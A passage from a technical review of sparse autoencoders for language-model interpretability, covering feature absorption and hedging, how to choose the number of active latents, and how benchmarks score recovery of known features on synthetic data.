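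HierarchicalTopK, which Balagansky and colleagues used to train one SAE for many sparsity levels, affects feature hierarchies differently from Matryoshka training. It averages the reconstruction error from the strongest latent alone, the strongest two and so on up to $k$. The order of the latents depends on the input, whereas Matryoshka SAEs use the same order for every input. With a budget of one latent, a combined "dog and animal" latent reconstructs a dog perfectly, while a pure "animal" or "dog" latent leaves an error of 1. This objective should therefore encourage absorption. Balagansky and colleagues found that automated interpretability scores were almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, but such scores may not reveal the gaps that absorption creates.

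Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey suggested in 2024 that an SAE should minimise description length, the number of bits needed to communicate its code, instead of the number of active latents. A latent that fires on half of inputs takes a full bit per input to describe, and one that fires on 1% takes only 0.08. In general, a latent with firing frequency $p$ costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

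bits per input if each latent is described separately. This leaves out the bits for strengths and for the dictionary, which don't affect the main point. Applied to the two examples above, it gives the following.

| | Mean L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent features at 50%, one latent each | 1 | 2.00 |
| The same with a "both" latent | 0.75 | 2.43 |
| "Animal" and "dog", one latent each | 0.4 | 1.35 |
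| The same with absorption | 0.3 | 1.19 |

Minimizing description length instead favors separate latents over the combined one. This also holds at frequencies other than 50%, because describing independent features one at a time is the shortest way to communicate which ones are active.

Minimizing description length doesn't fix absorption, at least in this form. Because "animal" and "dog" are not independent, describing them separately wastes bits on the impossible case of a dog that isn't an animal. A better scheme would specify whether there is a dog only when there is an animal, which takes 1.16 bits. But the absorbed code also takes 1.16 bits if the scheme uses the fact that its two latents never fire together. The two description lengths are then equal, so favouring the hierarchy requires another criterion.

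### Whether a combined latent is always an error

If two features always occur together in fixed proportions, no method that uses only the activations can separate them. A single latent for the pair is then the best available description of the data, though it could prove incomplete on new text.

Combinations whose parts also occur separately are harder to judge. Bricken and colleagues found latents for "the" in mathematical prose and "the" in physics writing, and wider SAEs split these further. They suggested that the model's own features might be even more specific. Till thought it more likely that the model had separate features for "the" and for the subject matter, and that the SAE had merged them. Activating examples can't distinguish these explanations, because the latent would fire on "the" in mathematical text under either one.

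Till suggested checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and "mathematical prose". If it is, the combination adds nothing to its parts. If a substantial part of the direction is left over, the model may represent the combination separately, in which case a latent for it would be correct. Such a feature could help the model predict the next word, since different words tend to follow "the" in a proof and in a novel.

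Chanin and colleagues cite an earlier decomposition of this kind. The experiment trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and split a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The result is suggestive, but the second SAE has a sparsity constraint too, so its parts may also be mixtures.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one shared latent is the cheaper code for a whole family. They use "absorption" for a parent direction replacing its children, almost the reverse of what Chanin and colleagues mean. In their model, each child, such as "apple" or "pear", is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction and a perpendicular part of length $\alpha$ that is unique to it. With $k$ children active at once, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2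 k$ for the lost details. The shared latent is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.33 with four. With only one active child, the shared latent never has a lower penalty. This limits what the formula can explain about text where most tokens name only one thing.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for this pattern in SAEs for Pythia 160M, using families of related nouns. They measured how much better decoder directions matched the parent than its children. In held-out families, this difference followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Yet pushing activations along a child's direction changed the model's output about as much as pushing along the parent's. The model evidently uses the space the family occupies, but this doesn't show which directions in that space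 are its features.

The harm from a merged latent depends on how people use it, even if it misdescribes the model. Chanin and colleagues don't object to an SAE having separate latents for words that start with "L" and "l", because a user can find both and combine them. Absorption is much worse for detection, because a latent that appears to track deception but misses arbitrary kinds of it would give false reassurance.

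The missing information is still in the SAE's output. When the input is about a dog, the absorbing "dog" latent supplies the whole animal direction, so summing every latent's contribution along that direction gives the correct strength. The same calculation would detect the "S" in "short". But it requires already knowing the direction, for instance from a probe trained on labelled examples, and there are no such labels for many of the properties people hope to find with an SAE.

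## Setting the number of active latents

Papers that introduce a new kind of SAE nearly always plot reconstruction error against L0, with one curve for each of several designs trained at several levels of sparsity. Allowing more active latents lowers the error, so the curves slope downwards, and the design with the lowest curve counts as the best. A user can pick any point on the curve that seems sparse enough.

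This practice assumes that a lower error at the same L0 means a better SAE. It also assumes that any reasonably low L0 is valid, because lowering it only makes fewer latents fire without changing the dictionary's directions. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* describes and rejects both assumptions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue against them in *Sparse but Wrong* (2025). In their toy models, an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong directions and can have a lower error than the true dictionary.

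### Toy models with a known L0

The smallest of these models has five perpendicular features and a true L0 of 2. One feature, $f_0$, is correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features. When the SAE's L0 was 1.8 and the correlation was 0.4, the latents for the other four features each contained some of $f_0$'s direction. With a correlation of −0.4, they contained a negative amount of it, and with no correlation, the latents didn't mix features. The mixing grew as the SAE's L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents hardly resembled the features.

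The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them and strengths close to 1. The true L0 is 11, and the SAE has 50 latents.

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixes correlated features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | the 50 true features |
| 18 | many correct latents, and others that mix features |

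The stated firing frequencies in this set-up fall evenly from 34.5% to 5%, which gives a mean L0 of 9.9 instead of 11. For the 25 most common features, the stated frequencies add up to 6.8, but the paper gives an L0 of 7.6. Both sums are about 10% too low, so the real frequencies were probably a little higher than stated, and 11 is probably right.

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes an earlier experiment with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the feature that was correlated with all the others into every other latent. At 3, the latents for the ten or so most common features were completely broken. At 6, a few latents were slightly off, and at 8 most were broken, but without the systematic mixing seen at low L0. So an L0 that is too low first damages the latents for common features, while one that is too high first damages those for rare features.

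### Why the wrong dictionary has the lower error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso took the correct SAE from the 50-feature experiment and limited it to an average of five active latents per input. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at an L0 of 5, whose latents mixed features. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, although their latents bore almost no relation to the features. The correct SAE would therefore score worse than the trained SAEs on the usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity.

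The true dictionary does badly because it has to leave out about six active features per input. A mixed dictionary can recover part of what is missing. Suppose an input contains "thunder" and "rain", two perpendicular features of strength 1, but the SAE has room to fire only the "thunder" latent. If that latent points exactly along its feature, the squared error from the missing rain is 1. Tilting the latent slightly, to "thunder" plus 0.1 of "rain", lowers the error to 0.80. The tilt adds an error of only 0.01 when there is thunder without rain, and 0.02 when both latents fire. It therefore lowers the average error unless the SAE very rarely runs out of room. Even then, a smaller tilt helps, because halving the tilt roughly halves the reduction in error but quarters the added error.

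This is a form of feature hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) introduced the term for SAEs with fewer latents than there are features. Such an SAE merges components of correlated features because a latent that carries part of a missing feature reduces the reconstruction error. Setting L0 too low causes the same problem even if the SAE has a latent for every feature, because too few of them can fire. Hedging results from minimizing reconstruction error, unlike absorption, which results from the pressure for sparsity.

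Two theorems in *Sparse but Wrong* state the argument for perpendicular features.

- Take two features that sometimes occur together, and an SAE with two latents that can fire only one at a time. The SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the two features.
- Take any number of features, and a TopK SAE with one latent for each. If some inputs have more active features than the SAE can fire latents, the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error. Some small tilt improves it, so training would move away from it.

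To illustrate the first theorem, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suppose that one feature is active alone on 40% of inputs and that it is active together with a second feature on another 40%. Separate latents give an average error of 0.4, and a mixed latent lowers it to 0.15. A dictionary with one latent for the first feature and one for the sum of the two features has no error. This is the absorbed solution for "animal" and "dog", since the second feature never occurs without the first. Hedging and absorption can therefore be hard to tell apart at a low L0.

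The theorems don't quite match the experiments. In the theorems, a positive tilt helps whenever features sometimes occur together. But the five-feature SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed negatively correlated ones with a negative sign. This is probably because the theorems leave out the SAE's constant offsets, which can supply the average amount of whatever the active latents miss. With offsets, a positive tilt helps only if the missing feature is more common than usual when the latent fires, and a negative tilt helps only if it is less common.

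When L0 is too high, several dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly. In the first section's triangle example, the true directions need one active latent per input, while the four arrows sometimes need two. If the SAE is allowed two, minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the true directions.

Mixed latents are a particular problem for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a latent's direction to the model's activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that adding a mixed direction activates several features at once, perhaps in a combination that never occurs in text. A negative component could be worse, since the reverse of a feature's direction may not represent anything. They suspect that mixed latents contribute to the disappointing results of steering with SAEs, but haven't tested this.

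### Finding the bend

For a language model, nobody knows the true L0 or the true directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for signs of mixing in the decoder. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If many latents contain a bit of the same common feature, their directions become more alike. Two latents that would otherwise be perpendicular and that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. For comparison, random directions in 2,000 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.018.

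In the 50-feature toy model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. It rose steeply as L0 fell below that value and was fairly flat just above it.

1. Train SAEs of the same width on the same data at a range of L0s.
2. Plot $c_{\text{dec}}$ against L0.
3. Find the bend, which is the point where the curve starts to climb steeply as L0 falls.
4. If labelled data are available, check whether the latents are also most useful near that L0.

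For the last step, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a labelled property of the text from only a few latents, here one or 16. The benchmark has more than 100 such tasks and comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by Kantamneni et al. (2025), who found that simple methods without SAEs matched SAEs on several other tasks. A high probing score therefore doesn't mean that an SAE is the best tool, but it is still useful for comparing SAEs.

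The SAEs had 32,768 latents, and most were trained on 500 million tokens.

| Model and layer | Decoder similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | bend near 200, with a clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | bend near 200, with the minimum somewhere in a long flat stretch above it |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, BatchTopK | minimum near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, JumpReLU | minimum at about 250 to 300 |

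In all four cases, probing worked best near the bend. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure based on how strongly ordinary inputs project onto the decoder directions. The best L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B was 200 to 250 by that measure, and probing also worked best in that range.

Most public SAEs for language models have an L0 below 100, so if the estimate is right, they should show substantial mixing. The comparison by Bussmann and colleagues in the previous section measured absorption in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 40, about a fifth of the estimated value. Their SAEs were also twice as wide, so their best L0 may be higher still. The low L0 could therefore explain part of the absorption they measured in the ordinary SAE.

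The evidence for this is stronger at the low end than at the high end. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that Kantamneni and colleagues and Bussmann and colleagues had already seen SAEs with a low L0 do worse on practical tasks. At the high end, the curve for layer 5 of Gemma has a flat stretch, so it can't be used to pick one value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend $c_{\text{dec}}$ mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly wrong, especially one that is too low, and suggest combining it with other tests. They think $c_{\text{dec}}$ would be most useful for models in fields such as biology or chemistry, where there may be no labelled tasks for probing.

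The measure also misses some kinds of mixing. With 32,768 latents, there are about 537 million pairs. If every latent were blended with one partner, only 16,384 of those pairs would have a large similarity, and the average would hardly change. A high value also does not always indicate an error. If a model's directions for different dog breeds overlap, a correct dictionary will contain that overlap.

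### Whether there is one correct L0

It is natural to speak of a correct L0 in the toy models because each has a fixed set of features and the SAE usually has one latent per feature. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the latents were cleanest and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6 instead of 11. The value 7.6 is the average number of active features among the 25 most common ones, which are the features an SAE this narrow should learn. Even at this L0, hedging mixed some of the other 25 features into the latents.

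The best L0 therefore depends on the width of the SAE. It should also depend on the text, since firing frequencies do. Gemma probably has more active features per token than the bend near 200 in an SAE with 32,768 latents would suggest, because the SAE likely leaves out many rarer features.

Most of the toy features are also perpendicular, although SAEs are meant for models whose features overlap. To test the effect of overlap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still lowest near the true L0. In the five-feature model, overlap made the SAE more fragile, and they used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 damaged it too much. But 50 features in 40 dimensions is mild superposition. *SynthSAEBench* is a harder test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. Its recommended SAEs have 4,096 latents, and an L0 of 25 seemed to suit most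 of them. A value below 34 makes sense if these SAEs mostly cover the more common features.

In that benchmark, raising L0 made latents fire on more of the inputs where their feature was present, but also on more inputs where it was absent, so the best L0 depends on which error matters more. It also depends on the score used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports on five kinds of SAE trained on synthetic data at L0s from 15 to 45. For four of them, the F1 score, which combines both kinds of firing error, fell steadily as L0 rose, while a score for how well the decoder directions matched the true ones rose gently or levelled off. Choosing L0 by F1 would therefore give 15 for these SAEs, much lower than choosing it by the decoder score.

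The best number of active latents can also depend on the measure used in a practical task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) used SAE latents to adjust estimates of causal effects for differences between texts, with 8, 16, 32 or 64 active latents. Fewer active latents generally made the estimates more accurate, but a larger number improved coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true effect. The paper recommends choosing the number by the measure the user cares about most. This is compatible with the work of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who focus on whether each latent matches one feature, but their L0 needn't be the best for every purpose.

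Latents within one SAE can also need different settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected inputs onto the decoder directions of their BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma. If a latent is clean, most inputs should have a projection near zero, because its feature is usually absent. The projections were widely spread at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and more tightly clustered at 200. At 750, the cluster around zero was even tighter, but a large group of projections was above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, so that an L0 of 750 was too low for some latents and too high for others.

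JumpReLU SAEs can adapt to this because each latent has its own threshold. At high L0s, their decoder similarity rose much less than that of BatchTopK SAEs, and they did much better at probing. In the toy model, JumpReLU SAEs reached an L0 near the true 11 across a wide range of penalty strengths, so the exact strength mattered less. This doesn't seem to carry over fully to language models, because the JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma could still be trained at very different L0s.

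### Inputs with different numbers of features

If the features in the 50-feature model were independent, more than 40% of inputs would have more than 11 active features. BatchTopK can activate extra latents on those inputs, but TopK can't. By the second theorem, training a TopK SAE with $k = 11$ would therefore still favor mixing features, even though $k$ equals the true L0. To avoid this, $k$ would have to be close to the largest number of features active on any input.

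Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK as well, but didn't test it. A low number of active latents probably does similar harm in both, but there is less reason to expect the best number to be the same.

Some designs set the number of active latents for each input explicitly. *AdaptiveK* (2025) trains a linear probe to estimate the complexity $c$ of a text from the model's activation, and then sets

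$$k = k_{\min} + \frac{k_{\max} - k_{\min}}{1 + e^{-s\left(\frac{c - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} - 0.5\right)}}$$

where $s$ controls how sharply $k$ rises with complexity. A text halfway between the simplest and the most complex gets a $k$ halfway between the two limits. This replaces a series of training runs at different L0s with a single run, but someone still has to choose the limits. With limits of 20 and 80, no input could have the 200 active latents that the Gemma results suggest, however complex it was.

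*SoftSAE* (2026) instead learns during training how many latents to use on each input. The method takes more computation, and the switch from soft selection in training to a hard choice of latents has to be handled carefully. The number it chooses correlates closely with the complexity of images and text, which is encouraging, but the correlation would be just as strong if every input got half as many latents as it needed. A more useful test of whether the number is right would be to run the method on synthetic data and compare the chosen number with the true number on each input.

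Another approach, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit to Lee and colleagues, uses the length of the activation to set the number of active latents. If feature directions are perpendicular, the squared length of an activation is the sum of the squared feature strengths, so the SAE can add latents until their combined length is close to that of the input. For "Canada" in the invented table, the three strongest features give a length of 1.58, compared with 1.61 for all four, so the number of latents depends on how close a match is required. SAEs that use this method seem to have a much higher L0 than most researchers consider practical. That seems less of a problem if the usual values are too low, though overlapping feature directions would also make the calculation inaccurate.

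### Adjusting L0 during training

Some methods adjust L0 while the SAE trains. *SynthSAEBench* includes a controller for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs that raises the sparsity penalty when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are. This lets researchers compare different designs at the same L0, but they have to choose the target themselves.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried to find the right L0 automatically, by changing L0 every 100 training steps and following the slope of $c_{\text{dec}}$ towards its minimum. The search has to start above the right L0, because an SAE that spends time at too low a value may never recover. It also needs a slight downward push on L0 to cross the range above the right value where $c_{\text{dec}}$ is flat. The decoder takes many steps to respond to each change, so the search can easily overshoot. The method worked very well on toy data but needed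 a lot of tuning on language models, which removes much of its advantage over training SAEs at several fixed values.

A simpler idea, from *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, is to add the reconstruction errors at two L0s, one too low and one too high. The true L0 was about 5, and the post used 4 and 8. Some hedging remained when the two errors had equal weight, but the SAE recovered all the features when the error at 8 had 20 times the weight. The low setting apparently ruled out the degenerate solutions that are possible at 8, while the high setting penalized hedging. This method needs only a rough range for the true L0, but the post found the right weight by comparing the latents with known features, which isn't possible for a language model.

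## Checking whether the learned features are the true ones

An SAE can have the right number of active latents even if those latents don't match the true features. On synthetic data, researchers can check the match directly because they chose the features. The result depends on whether they compare directions or firing patterns, and on whether they weight rare features as much as common ones. For a language model, researchers have no list of true features, so they rely on indirect tests. SAEs with partly random weights do surprisingly well on some of these tests.

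### Scoring the match

The simplest score for direction takes each true feature $f_i$ and finds the latent whose decoder direction $d_j$ is closest to it:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

A feature counts as recovered if this cosine exceeds some threshold, such as 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 is fairly lenient, because a latent that contains 0.75 units of an unrelated, perpendicular feature for every unit of the right one still has a cosine of 0.8. One latent can also count as recovering two features if their directions overlap enough.

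One-to-one matching prevents this double counting. It pairs latents with features so that no latent or feature appears twice and the total cosine is as large as possible. *SynthSAEBench* averages the absolute cosines of the pairs and calls the result the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. An MCC of 0.3 is poor, because a random direction in that benchmark has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest feature.

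A score for firing pattern treats the latent as a detector. Its precision is the share of its firings on which the feature is really present, and its recall is the share of the feature's appearances on which it fires. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 ignores inputs where the latent and the feature are both inactive. If it counted them as successes, a latent that never fires would seem to be an excellent detector of a feature that is active on 0.1% of inputs, since the two agree on the other 99.9%.

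The same false-positive rate lowers F1 more when a feature is rare. Suppose a latent always fires when its feature is present, and also fires on 0.1% of the other inputs. If the feature's frequency is 1%, F1 is 0.95. If it is 0.01%, most of the firings are false positives and F1 is only 0.17.

### When directions and firings disagree

In the earlier example, "animal" is active on 30% of inputs and "dog" on 10%, every dog is an animal, and the two directions are perpendicular. Under absorption, the "animal" latent has the right direction but does not fire on dogs. The "dog" latent fires on exactly the right inputs, but it points halfway between the "dog" and "animal" directions.

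Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use a related rearrangement that leaves all the firing patterns intact. If a child feature $j$ never occurs without its parent $i$, then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

where $z$ is a strength and $a$ a direction. The parent latent now fires more strongly on dogs, and the child's direction subtracts the excess. Here is how the solutions score when both features have strength 1 and $\lambda = 1$.

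| Solution | "animal": cosine | "animal": F1 | "dog": cosine | "dog": F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Rearranged as above | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.8, "dog" counts as missed in both altered solutions, although its latent is a perfect dog detector. The true dictionary and both altered solutions give exact reconstructions. The rearranged solution also has the same L0 as the true dictionary, so the usual measurements, reconstruction error and L0, would not distinguish the two.

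F1 also depends on how researchers pair latents with features. In the altered solutions, the "dog" latent has the same absolute cosine similarity with "animal" as with "dog". Pairing it with "animal" would give it an F1 of 0.5.

MCC and F1 can move in opposite directions when only the data change. When *SynthSAEBench* made the strength of each feature vary more from input to input, MCC rose and F1 fell for every kind of SAE. Strong activations probably make a direction easier to learn, but weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

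### When a sparse code is unique

There would be little point in checking for the true features if several different sets could explain the same activations equally well. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that, for a known dictionary, an activation has only one sparsest code if few enough features are active. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. If an activation is a sum of $k$ directions and

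$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other combination of $k$ or fewer directions gives the same activation. With $\mu = 0.1$, the right side is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active features.

The proof is by contradiction. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. The other directions would have to cancel the one with the largest coefficient, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$ of it. The combination therefore needs at least $1/\mu$ other directions, or $1 + 1/\mu$ in total, which is impossible when $2k$ is smaller than $1 + 1/\mu$.

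The proof concerns one activation at a time, so it needs a limit on how many features are active on that input, regardless of how often each one fires. If a million features each fire on one input in 10,000, every feature is rare, but an average of 100 are active per input, far more than the guarantee for $\mu = 0.1$ allows. The same guarantee covers five features that fire on every input, provided that no others are ever active.

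The theorem applies when the dictionary is already known and the sum is exact. An SAE has to learn the dictionary, and five features that are always active together would be very hard to learn, since many other sets of five directions could produce the same activations. Learning the dictionary therefore requires that the combination of active features vary across inputs, as well as that few features be active on each input.

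Peng and colleagues prove a version for unknown dictionaries. They assume that at most $K$ features are active on any input and that every combination of $K$ features occurs, with enough variation in strength. They consider only dictionaries in which small combinations of directions never come close to cancelling. Any such dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must use at least $K$ directions on some input, and at least $2K$ if it has fewer directions than the true dictionary.

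The result is strong, but its assumption about combinations doesn't hold for language. For example, no text mentions a dog that isn't an animal. When such a combination never occurs, the directions are no longer unique, as the rearrangement above shows.

### A test with 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether SAEs recover the true features from synthetic activations built from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. The features fired independently, with about 20 active per input, and their strengths were mostly close to 1. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the number of features in the data and the approximate number active per input. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

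| Firing frequencies | SAE | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.625% | TopK | 99.9% |
| All 0.625% | BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 |
| From 0.0003% to 6.3% | TopK | 43% |
| From 0.0003% to 6.3% | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7% to 9% |

With equal frequencies, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost nothing, even though they and BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance. With unequal frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, so explained variance did not show that TopK had found several times as many features as the others.

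The paper suggests that TopK does better because its hard limit allows fewer alternative solutions. That may be right, but TopK's success is a little surprising, because about 44% of inputs have more than 20 active features, and the previous section gave a reason to expect some mixing of features in that case. A threshold of 0.8 would hide moderate mixing, so TopK's success is compatible with that expectation.

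The test also packs 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions. The closest pair has a cosine of about 0.5, so the Donoho-Elad guarantee covers only one active feature. TopK succeeded with 20, so this worst-case guarantee is very conservative here. For 20 active features, the compressed-sensing expression $k \ln(n/k)$ from an earlier section is about 102, slightly more than the number of dimensions even before including the unknown constant.

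Crowding makes the firing patterns harder to recover than the directions. Suppose an SAE had the true dictionary and read each feature with a dot product. With 20 active features of strength 1, interference would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$. Roughly 40 inactive features would read above 1, and only about seven of the 20 highest readings would belong to active features. A trained encoder might improve on this, but probably not by much when the directions are spread so evenly. So TopK may well have found 99.9% of the directions, which were all the experiment scored, while often firing the wrong latents.

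### Share of features and share of firings

The SAEs recovered only 9% of the features, but these were mainly the most frequent ones, which account for a large share of what is active on any input.

The unequal frequencies were log-uniform between $10^{-5.5}$ and $10^{-1.2}$, so each factor of ten in frequency contains about the same number of features. If an SAE recovers exactly the most frequent fraction $r$ of the features, those features account for about $1 - 10^{-4.3r}$ of all firings, where 4.3 is the width of the frequency range in powers of ten.

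| Share of features recovered | Rarest recovered feature fires on | Share of all firings |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3.2% of inputs | 50% |
| 9% | 2.6% of inputs | 59% |
| 43% | 0.09% of inputs | 99% |

By this estimate, the 57% of features that TopK missed account for only about 0.3 of the roughly 20 features active on an average input. The estimate slightly favors the SAEs, because they did not recover features strictly in order of frequency. The Matryoshka SAE, for example, found some moderately common features but missed some of the most common ones.

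The share of firings seems the better measure of how well an SAE summarises a typical activation, and TopK did very well on it. The share of features is more relevant to someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour, and even TopK missed more than half of the features. A paper that reports only one of these numbers can make the same SAE look very good or very poor, depending on which it reports.

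The estimate gives another reason to distrust explained variance. Since active features have similar strengths, a feature's share of the variance is close to its share of firings. TopK had directions for features that account for about 99% of the variance but explained only 71%, so most of the gap must come from imprecise directions or wrong firings rather than missing features. The other designs also explained 71%, but the features they recovered account for at most about 59% of the variance, so the rest must come from blended latents or latents that fired for the wrong feature.

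### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* has about five times as many features as the test above but much more room for them. At its true L0, $k \ln(n/k)$ is about 210, well below its 768 dimensions. It also has structure that the other test left out. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees in which a child can fire only if its parent does, siblings never fire together, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. There are also weak random correlations between features.

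The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features, on the grounds that SAEs for language models have fewer latents than the model has features. MCC and F1 average over matched pairs or latents, so an SAE that learned 4,096 features perfectly would score 1.0 despite missing three-quarters of all the features. Measuring the share of all 16,384 features recovered, as the previous test did, would give it 25%.

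No SAE came close to a perfect F1 score. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents, with an F1 of about 0.88 at their best L0, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Logistic-regression probes trained on the same kind of activations with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover information that the SAEs missed. Because the features here are linear by construction, this is good evidence that nonlinear features don't explain every SAE failure.

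Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on both MCC and F1. They choose their active latents one at a time, each time taking the latent that best fits what the previous ones left unexplained. When the benchmark packed the features into fewer dimensions, the other SAEs explained less variance, as expected, but Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more, while their latents matched the features less well. Their more powerful encoder seems to exploit the overlaps between features, which improves reconstruction without showing which features are active.

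*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also ran its four designs on this benchmark, and its ranking was quite different from the one in the benchmark's own experiments. At an L0 of 20, the average best cosine was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Matryoshka came first in the earlier experiments, though these didn't include TopK. The training settings may explain much of the difference, and the average best cosine isn't the same score as MCC. Neither ranking deserves much weight until someone runs all the designs with the same settings and scores.

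### Whether benchmarks track recovery

Synthetic data can also help check whether SAE benchmarks are reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* ran synthetic versions of three tests from SAEBench, the standard suite for language-model SAEs, on 35 SAEs trained on the data above. It then compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with their rankings by MCC and F1. One test was sparse probing, described in the previous section, and the other two remove latents.

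- Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that has learned to rely on the wrong property, such as gender when predicting profession. It removes the latents most associated with that property and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents that matter most for one class, such as one profession, and checks that classifiers for the other classes still work.

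| Test | Latents used | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 16 | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |

Sparse probing performs best. The row above shows its results for properties that combine features inside and outside the SAE's expected range. It tracks MCC more closely than F1 does, probably because the classifier sets its own threshold for each latent and can ignore weak false activations. But it saturates early on single features, which nearly every trained SAE detected with more than 99% accuracy even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

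The other two tests look much worse. With ten latents, spurious correlation removal ranked a perfect dictionary with perfect activations below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents, both tests gave real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B lower scores as training went on. The paper recommends against using either test, which seems right.

### Consistency across sizes, datasets and runs

If a network has true features, different SAEs should find the same ones. For a long time, the evidence suggested that they often don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reported that SAEs differing only in their random seed shared about 30% of their features.

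Peng and colleagues offer an explanation based on frequency. Sort the features from most to least frequent, and let the SAE have $m$ latents. Their "recovery principle" says that a sufficiently good SAE recovers feature $i$, by both direction and firing pattern, whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$ or on the total number of features. The sum is how often the features beyond the first $m$ fire in total. Common features should therefore appear in every SAE, and different SAEs should disagree mainly about the rare ones.

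The number of features active per input determines whether the features are identifiable, while an SAE that is too narrow to learn them all will find a subset that depends on how often each one fires. The theorem assumes that exactly $K$ features are active on every input and that no feature fires only when another does. Its guarantee is also weak. If the frequency of feature $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{1.2}$, an SAE with 64 times as many latents is guaranteed to find only about twice as many features. In simulations, the SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

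The test used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

- About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of the five wider SAEs.
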